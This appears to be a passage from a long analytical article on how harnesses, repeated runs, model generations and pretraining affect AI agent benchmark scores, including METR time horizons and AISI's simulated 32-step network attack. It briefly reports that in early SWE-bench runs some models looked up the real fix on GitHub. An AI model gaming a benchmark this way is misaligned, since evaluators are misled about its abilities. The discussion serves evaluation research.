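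### Which harness measures the model?

ARC Prize originally allowed no special harness for official scores because it wanted to measure how well models handle unfamiliar tasks, not how well people had prepared them. Early tests supported this concern. Researchers built harnesses after seeing only three of the public games. One harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but the model still scored 0% on bp35 with it. ARC Prize also wrote a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. A common, minimal interface avoids these problems and lets people compare models from different developers.

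OpenAI replies that a minimal harness also involves design choices that affect the score. OpenAI trained its models to do long tasks with their earlier reasoning available, and they work that way in its products. Deleting that reasoning after each move puts them in conditions unlike both their training and their normal use. The human testers got no scratch pad, but they could remember their earlier thinking.

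ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely accepted this point. In a reply reported by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs are public. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

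The Standard harness tests a real ability, deciding what to write down, and Astra is unusually good at it. The Provider Adapter is a better guide to what an agent can do in practice, because people rarely use a model that forgets its reasoning after every step. But the preserved reasoning is hidden, so outsiders can't inspect what the model remembered.

The distinction between general and specialised harnesses isn't always clear either. PRO-LONG's prompt tells the agent that a higher score means it has cleared a level, and suggests ways to analyse the boards. Opus 5 scored 99.95% without these hints, which Wu and colleagues had removed from the prompt for that run.

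### New models, restored memory and combined parts

The scores in the official or Standard harness come closest to showing the effect of newer models alone. On the semi-private games, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. With full memory, Astra scored 99.9%. If the effect of newer models is counted first, they contributed about 62 points and memory about 37.

However, if ARC Prize had restored the memory first, some of the points now credited to newer models might have been credited to memory. To separate the effects of model and memory for the last two models at maximum effort, ARC Prize would need a semi-private score for GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction. The interaction gain between model and memory is 98.6 − 62.7 − x + 7.8, or 43.7 − x, where x is that missing score. If the two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score,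 as they did its score on the public games, x would be about 22% and the interaction gain about 21 points. That is only a guess, but it suggests that memory may add more to the score of a model that is better at using it.

Even so, most of the harness's contribution here came from restoring the models' access to their earlier reasoning. OpenAI trained its models to use that reasoning, but the official harness deleted it. Restoring it revealed abilities the models already had, so part of the jump in scores between July and September came from correcting the measurement.

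Weaker evidence suggests that tools add a further gain. Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, a set of tests by a company that makes agent software, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15% on the public games in its first run with the company's harness. On the same games, the model had scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. A harness can therefore add more than memory. But this was one run on games that the harness's designers could study in advance, and without ablations it doesn't show which parts of the harness mattered or whether they had to work together.

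The leading models now score too close to 100% for the benchmark to distinguish between them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. The list omits the harness used for each score, though its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's result with the Provider Adapter.

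## Coding agents with the model fixed and the harness changed

The official harness for ARC-AGI-3 deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so restoring it brought a large gain. Everyday coding harnesses already keep a record of the agent's work, and their developers compete over less basic features, such as better editing tools, planning aids and more detailed instructions. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested whether a fuller set of these features helps coding agents solve more tasks.

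The comparison covered three harnesses. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool, a command line, and stops when the conversation no longer fits in the model's context window. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode are full products, with separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, long instructions and automatic compaction of long conversations. At every step, Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, OpenCode about 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent about 800.

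Seven models ran in all three harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each of which should take an experienced programmer at least an hour. Four of the models also attempted the benchmark's easier tasks. The agents had no internet access because in early runs DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the real fix on GitHub in 71% of attempts.

### Swaps compared with reruns

Most earlier comparisons ran each model once in each harness, but agents' scores vary even when nothing changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of twelve setups ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the model's randomness to zero didn't remove the variation. Liu and Han therefore reran every model in at least one harness with nothing changed, and used the reruns as a baseline.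 The table shows the average number of the 45 hard tasks each model solved per run. The last column gives the largest difference between two runs of the same model in the same harness.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Largest difference between reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.5 | 14.0 | 11.0 | 2 tasks |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.5 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 3 tasks |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.0 | 22.0 | 19.0 | 2 tasks |
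| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20.5 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 3 tasks |
| HY4-Preview | 23.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 | 3 tasks |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27.0 | 1 task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 1 task |

(Technical faults removed one or two tasks from two of the Qwen3.8-27B runs.)

Each of the three harnesses came first on two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first on the seventh, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, the harnesses were within 1.5 points of one another. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 tasks in every harness, so Claude Code gave it no measurable advantage on these tasks, although Anthropic makes both. The choice of model mattered far more, with single runs ranging from 10 solved tasks to 38.

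Swapping the harness also changed the outcomes of about as many tasks as a rerun. A typical pair of runs differed on 13% of the hard tasks, or about six of the 45, in both cases, and on 26% when the model was changed. If each harness had its own strengths, it should keep solving the same tasks that others fail. With the two Qwen models, Liu and Han found 12 cases in which only one of two harnesses solved a task in each of two runs. The same harness solved it both times in five cases, and the successful harness changed in seven.

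With 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would go undetected about half the time. With 445 scored tasks, differences of about 5 points can be detected reliably. On that larger set, eight of the twelve differences between pairs of harnesses running the same model were within 5 points, judging by their 90% confidence intervals. The average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was within 2 points.

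The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show how a single run can mislead. In the first run on the larger set, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. Confirming a small improvement therefore takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

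Removing parts of Claude Code made little difference either. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the hard tasks with the complete harness and 36 or 37 without the file-editing tools, since it could edit files through the command line instead. Without the command line it couldn't run tests, but still solved 34. It also solved 34 with a year-old release of Claude Code, at less than half the cost.

Even mini-SWE-agent runs the loop, keeps the history and gives the model a command line for searching, editing and testing code. The experiment measures what a full product adds to those basics, so small differences between working harnesses don't mean that a model could do without one.

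### The exceptions and the cost

Two differences between harnesses were too large to dismiss. On the larger task set, Qwen3.8-27B's success rate was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in either of the other two harnesses. The most likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code usually prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended with a response being cut off, and 33 of them failed.

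Liu and Han tested this explanation by raising OpenCode's limit on 73 affected tasks. Successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits the explanation but isn't statistically significant. Giving OpenCode a version of Claude Code's prompt to continue brought only a small, uncertain improvement. OpenCode's shorter time limit wasn't the cause, because none of its attempts on the larger set reached it.

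The other exception favoured OpenCode. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 27 of the hard tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a difference of 14 points. Liu and Han do not identify a cause. This was the largest of 21 differences on a small set of tasks, so some of it is probably due to chance. On the larger set, the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart.

The harnesses differed more clearly in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, but Claude Code's success rate was not detectably higher. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cheapest and most expensive harnesses differed by less than 10% in cost per attempt. A simple harness isn't always cheap, because the agent may need more steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and each step sent the growing history to the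 model again.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a similar pattern with three open-source harnesses, two models and 50 terminal tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. Some of that factor may come from the harnesses counting tokens differently.

### METR's comparison

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. METR normally uses two harnesses of its own, and sceptics suspected that commercial harnesses would give much longer horizons. In February 2026 METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

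One of METR's harnesses, ReAct, is the basic agent loop. The other, Triframe, uses several model calls for each action. One call gives advice, some propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated action. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with longer instructions and a better editing tool. Claude Code can also start sub-agents.

METR judged the differences by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the results and recalculating the time horizons. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly what two equal harnesses would produce. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but not strongly enough to rule out chance.

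These percentages show which harness tended to come out ahead, but not how large a difference could have gone undetected. The test was also limited by its use of the general GPT-5 model, since the specialised GPT-5-Codex might be better at using Codex. The METR researcher doubted that the specialised model would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller improvement could matter. The connection between the products and METR's testing system was still rough. A shortage of tokens probably wasn't the problem, since raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its result.

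The products may also do better with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering more help to a user who didn't exist, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed a poor plan until it had ticked off every item. A programmer watching the agent could have corrected either mistake. METR's test is therefore a better guide to unsupervised work than to the value of these products in daily use.

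### Why other studies found larger gaps

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue, by contrast, that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models of similar ability. Part of their evidence comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran the same models in SWE-Agent, a harness built for software work, and in a general-purpose harness. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in the general-purpose harness. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points.

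On a set of 50 tasks, a gap of 34 percentage points is 17 tasks, which is too many to be due to chance. But the scores alone don't show whether the agents failed to solve the problems or solved them but didn't deliver the solutions in a form the benchmark could use.

The way a model's changes are delivered to a benchmark can greatly affect its score. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, on 350 software repair tasks using two adapters, the code that links a harness to a benchmark. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write out its changes as a patch, a text file in a strict format. The benchmark couldn't apply 69% of these patches, and GLM 5.1 solved only 19.3% of the tasks. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's own software extracted the changes. The same model in the same harness solved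 71.2%. If one harness is connected well and another badly, a comparison between them could therefore mostly measure the difference between their adapters.

Some gaps remained with a shared adapter and three runs of every combination. Across seven harnesses, the best and worst differed by about 10 points with GLM 5.1, 24 with Qwen 3.6-flash and 10 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GenericAgent, a harness designed to save tokens, scored lowest and was cheapest with every model. Without GenericAgent and a variant built from it, the gaps shrink to about 4, 10 and 6 points. Hermes Agent scored highest with all three models, each time 1.9 points ahead of OpenClaw. This is modest evidence that one harness can be slightly better across several models, which Liu and Han didn't find among their three.

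The paper that makes the leaderboard argument also reports its own experiment, which tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks, twice each. The basic harness had no retries or compaction. The fullest one had both, and also checked the agent's output and could return to an earlier state. Moving from the basic harness to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while the models differed by at most 5 points within any one harness.

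This design makes the harness's effect look larger relative to the model's, because the researchers chose models of nearly equal ability and made the harnesses very different. They also report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons, but some of those leads were only half a point. The gain from the fuller harness is stronger evidence, since all three models improved at both steps. That gain is harder to reconcile with mini-SWE-agent's good results, since that harness has no compaction either. One possible reason is that these agents had only 50 steps per task, compared with 300 in Liu and Han's tests, so each wasted step used up a larger share of their limit.

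Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reported larger reversals in *When Agents Fail* (October 2026). They ran four models in four harnesses, four times each, on the same 45 hard tasks that Liu and Han used. The table shows the average success rate and, in brackets, the share of runs that ended normally and produced a patch the benchmark could apply.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
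| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1% (99%) | 32.2% (99%) | 35.6% (94%) | 36.1% (99%) |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1% (48%) | 62.8% (95%) | 52.2% (87%) | 30.6% (71%) |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6% (26%) | 48.9% (95%) | 42.2% (96%) | 10.6% (39%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0% (81%) | 22.2% (89%) | 25.0% (92%) | 26.7% (98%) |

DeepSeek beat MiniMax by nearly 6 points in Codex CLI but lost to it by more than 30 in OpenCode. Someone who tested the two models in only one harness could therefore pick the worse model for the other harness.

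Many of the largest gaps coincide with runs that crashed or delivered no usable patch. DeepSeek's runs nearly always ended properly, and its success rate varied by only 5 points. Kimi's success rate was 38 points lower in Codex CLI than in OpenCode, and only 39% of its Codex CLI runs ended properly. If 95% had ended properly, as in OpenCode, and the additional runs had succeeded as often as the others that ended properly, Kimi would have solved about 25% of the tasks there. Bad endings would then account for roughly 15 of the 38 points. The rest could come from other problems between the model and the harness, or from real differences in how well the harness helped the model.

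By the four-way comparison, MiniMax and OpenCode have a large interaction gain of 36 points, because switching from Codex CLI to OpenCode raised MiniMax's score by 32 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 4. But much of this gain comes from avoiding the bad match between MiniMax and Codex CLI, rather than from two good parts making something new possible.

Bjarnason and colleagues also found a large gap between harnesses. Over ten runs, the coding model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in their own minimal harness and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which has more features. Chance can't explain a difference of almost 29 points, but the model did worse in the harness with more features, so the gap doesn't support the idea that adding features makes a model more capable.

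### Weaker and stronger models

In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, the choice of harness mattered most for Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest of the three models. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how the harness's effect varies with model strength by running ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. The pattern was less regular among the DeepSeek models, where OpenCode's advantage was very small with the early DeepSeek-R1, larger with some middle generations, and only 0.6 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

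Liu and Han calculate that a single run on 300 tasks reliably detects only gaps of about 6 points or more, so the narrowing among the Qwen models could be due to chance. The change is larger in public results on SWE-bench Verified, where the OpenHands harness beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Mini-SWE-agent missed fewer tasks with the newer model, which left less room for improvement, but that explains only part of the fall. OpenHands's lead was equal to 29% of the tasks mini-SWE-agent missed with the older model and 16% of those it missed with the newer one.

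In a November 2026 test, none of three fuller harnesses beat mini-SWE-agent with any of four models. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents 58 chains of requests, each of which built on the same evolving code. Seven of the twelve differences between a fuller harness and mini-SWE-agent were small enough to be due to chance, and the other five favoured mini-SWE-agent. The largest gap was 29 points, with GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex CLI.

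Stronger models may need less help from the harness. A model that can plan and keep track of its work gains little from a planning tool, and one that writes reliable commands gains little from a special editor. Training may also have reduced models' dependence on the harness, as Hu and colleagues suggest. Developers have paid great attention to software repair, and a model that practises many repairs can learn to find a fault, edit the code and test the result without the harness guiding it through those steps.

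On Hu and colleagues' other two benchmarks, which ask agents to write whole programs from scratch or to use existing projects for varied goals, OpenCode mainly helped the stronger models. On the program-writing benchmark, it raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1% to 52.5%. If stronger models needed less help in general, OpenCode's advantage should shrink on these tasks too. The results fit better with the explanation that training on repairs is responsible, in which case the advantage should last longer on less familiar work. But these tasks are also longer and more open-ended than repairs, so a harness may help more with them whatever the model's training.

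Hu and colleagues also added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time on the program-writing benchmark. With Qwen3.7-Max, file tools added 4.6 points, and sub-agents that studied the target program's behaviour, compared outputs and reviewed the work added 5.9. Compaction lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because the summaries lost details the agent needed later. All the parts together added 7.4 points, more than any single part but less than 10.5, the sum of the two largest gains. Harmful parts may have hidden an extra gain from combining the others, but the result doesn't show one.

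Those who think the harness matters more than the model don't expect it to become less important as models improve. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* points out that developers have built more elaborate harnesses for better models, and argues that a better model makes fewer errors but still needs feedback to recover from them. But a more elaborate harness isn't necessarily more useful. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant gain with a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled.

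If models have learned in training to do some of what harnesses did for them, experiments with a fixed model will miss part of what harnesses contributed, because agents' earlier runs in those harnesses may have become training data. Liu and Han cite evidence that models can learn the habits of a particular harness. Models trained on runs from one harness lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to another, while the same kind of move affected the original models far less. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with practice at software repairs and one without, then run each in a simple harness and a full one. If training has taken over part of the harness's role, the full harness should help the copy without repair practice much more than the other.

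## Growth in task length from one model generation to the next

Many researchers use METR's time horizon to measure how quickly agents improve as new models replace old ones. It has grown exponentially since 2019. This may be because, in tasks with many steps, a small fall in the error rate per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. But the error rate could fall simply because the models got better.

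### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Choosing which of four file names is a script takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks, and the researchers averaged the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks.

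Agents then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, work that splits easily into independent pieces doesn't count as one long task, so 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour work. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Long tasks therefore require an agent to combine steps that depend on one another.

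The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour for the best models in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it doubled every 207 days. To find out what had changed, they read 63 failed runs. In 12 of GPT-4's 31 failed runs, the main problem was that it repeated an action that hadn't worked, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, better reasoning and better use of tools. An agent needs all of these to combine steps well, but they are mostly abilities that newer models had learned.

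### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the latest models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The set contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

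In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks. They report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

The choice of tasks can change the estimated trend as well as the latest figure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier expansion of the task set, cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the estimate for the whole period stayed at about 196 days.

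The times that people need for the tasks are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that treating these times in different ways changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

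Equal ratios of human time don't represent equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results for 26 AI systems to estimate that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, a modest improvement in a model can look like a large one. This can't explain the growth from 1 hour to 27 hours, which is outside that range.

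Models did worse on the more open-ended tasks in the update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Work inside companies may also be harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations came from a general capability index, so this comparison is weaker evidence than running the same agents on both kinds of work.

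### A constant rate of failure

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of work, counted in human time, and can't recover. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% time horizon h is its half-life:

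chance of success = 0.5^(t/h).

This is the horizon-length formula with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts the time horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the predicted horizons are 8.7 hours at 80%, about 4 hours at 90% and 23 minutes at 99%.

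In this model, the success rate per minute must rise from 98.8% to 99.96% for the horizon to grow from 59 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 27 hours. This increase of just over one percentage point removes 26 of every 27 failures. If each generation of models removes the same share of the remaining failures, the horizon will grow exponentially.

In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois similarly links the sense of sudden progress to greater reliability and lower error rates per step.

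### Measured horizons and the replies

Ord thought the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were close enough to what he had predicted, given the noise in the data. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for two later models, which fit his prediction less well.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
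| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

All three ratios are below 0.322, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Agents therefore succeed less often on short tasks than their half-lives imply, and more often on very long ones. The gap between the two horizons may be growing. In early 2026, commenters in the discussion *METR time horizons now 10x year* noticed that the horizons, which used to rise together, had begun to diverge. At GPT-5's ratio, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, instead of the 8.7 hours that a ratio of 0.322 would give.

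Ord changed his mind in 2026 and now thinks that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, as Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Zhao also cites a later analysis by Hamilton, which fits curves that imply ratios from about 0.15 to 0.28. This range includes all three ratios in the table.

Zhao replies that METR's curves can't show whether failure rates fall during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. For example, an agent might have a constant failure rate within each task, with a half-life of 8 hours on the easy half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the hard half. Averaged over all the tasks, its 50% horizon would be 91 minutes and its 80% horizon 20 minutes, almost exactly METR's figures for o3. Ord himself had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 essay.

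Repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If it had a 50% chance of success on each task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

This weakens the chain explanation of the trend. When an agent always fails a task, it most likely lacks something the task needs, and slightly better reliability on the other steps won't help. Some of the growth in horizons must come from tasks that models went from never completing to usually completing because they gained the missing ability.

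Repeated runs can also help distinguish the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, requiring four successful runs instead of one should make the 50% horizon four times shorter, because the agent has four times as many chances to fail. Zhao cites a calculation from METR's data in which the factor is only 2.3 or 2.4. Taken at face value, this means that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's new view. That would fit the evidence that errors in real runs come in clusters.

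The calculation assumes that the beginning of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length. Zhao tested this with chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. In the first experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B got the same first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. With another model, extending the problem from 48 steps to 96 lowered accuracy on the shared steps by 31.5 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause more of the drop than any other factor.

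These problems are artificial, and METR's tasks may behave differently. Still, the experiments show that a step's difficulty can depend on the length of the task. The half-life is a useful rule of thumb, but its rough fit to METR's data is poor evidence that agents fail because small, independent errors add up.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

AISI built a test that measures how far an agent gets before it fails, which METR's time horizons don't show. The agent has to complete 32 steps in sequence to take full control of a simulated corporate network. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take human experts 20 hours.

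With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and The Decoder gives the average for Opus 4.6 in the same comparison as 16.

No model completed an attack before Mythos Preview, which had a completion rate of 30%, but the average number of steps completed had already been rising. In the chain formula, every step has the same chance of success, p, and an agent stops at its first failure. It therefore completes p + p² + … + p³² steps on average, and its chance of finishing is p³². The last two columns below give the step accuracy, p, that would produce each average and the resulting completion rate.

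| Model | Average steps | Runs completed | Implied step accuracy | Implied completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10 million tokens | 1.7 | none | 63% | practically zero |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 10 million tokens | 9.8 | none | 91% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, comparison with Mythos Preview | 16 | none | 95.3% | 22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 | 97.6% | 46% |

Between the last two rows, average progress rises by less than 40%, while the implied completion rate more than doubles. The implied error rate per step roughly halves, from 4.7% to 2.4%. As in the fifty-step example, step accuracy improves substantially, and multiplying it over many steps produces the larger apparent jump in completion rate.

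The steps probably weren't equally hard. If Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and three of its ten runs reached 32, the other seven averaged about 18, little more than the average for Opus 4.6. Much of the improvement in the average therefore came from the runs that finished. A few difficult steps may have stopped most runs, and Mythos Preview may sometimes have got past them, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. Tokenfeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, that result could reflect chance as well as progress.

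Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, points out that Mythos Preview was roughly on trend in AISI's tests of single security skills, and that its most significant result came in the chained attack. The recombination claim predicts this pattern, but it could also appear if the model had become no better at combining its skills, because ordinary gains on each step multiply into a large gain over a 32-step attack. To show that the model had improved at combining skills, evaluators would need to measure its accuracy on each step separately and find that it finished the attack more often than the product of those accuracies.

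For the same model, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased average progress by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A 59% gain would give Opus 4.6 almost six more steps, or 15.6 in total, close to its average of 16 in the later comparison. It would give GPT-4o only one more step. Combining a better model with a larger budget may therefore add nearly five steps beyond the sum of their separate gains, though there may be no interaction when progress is measured in ratios.

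The token budget also affects comparisons between generations. If a tester had given GPT-4o 10 million tokens and Opus 4.6 100 million, about six of the roughly 14 extra steps Opus 4.6 completed would have come from its larger budget. The rise from 1.7 to 9.8 steps at a fixed budget is better evidence that the models improved. The conditions also favoured the agents. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* notes that AISI gave the model explicit instructions and network access.

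### Pretraining loss and the case for better models

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called *pretraining*. The model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over many tokens. The model has no tools or harness during this measurement, so a fall in loss can only come from the model itself.

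*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's record of this measure. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. If that is right, improving the components around a model mainly draws out abilities it gained in pretraining.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures for 13 models that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gives to the right next token now rises by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before.

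Some of this acceleration may be peculiar to OpenAI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects OpenAI catching up. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The blog's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text. Even if the acceleration was a one-time recovery, the models still got better at prediction, which could have contributed to longer time horizons in 2026.

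Pretraining can't explain most of the earlier growth. At the revised doubling time of 131 days, time horizons grow nearly fiftyfold in two years. Yet the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

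*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, points out that loss does not account for those training stages. One of those stages, reinforcement learning, taught models to combine operations in the string experiment, so some of the growth in time horizons may come from recombination during training.

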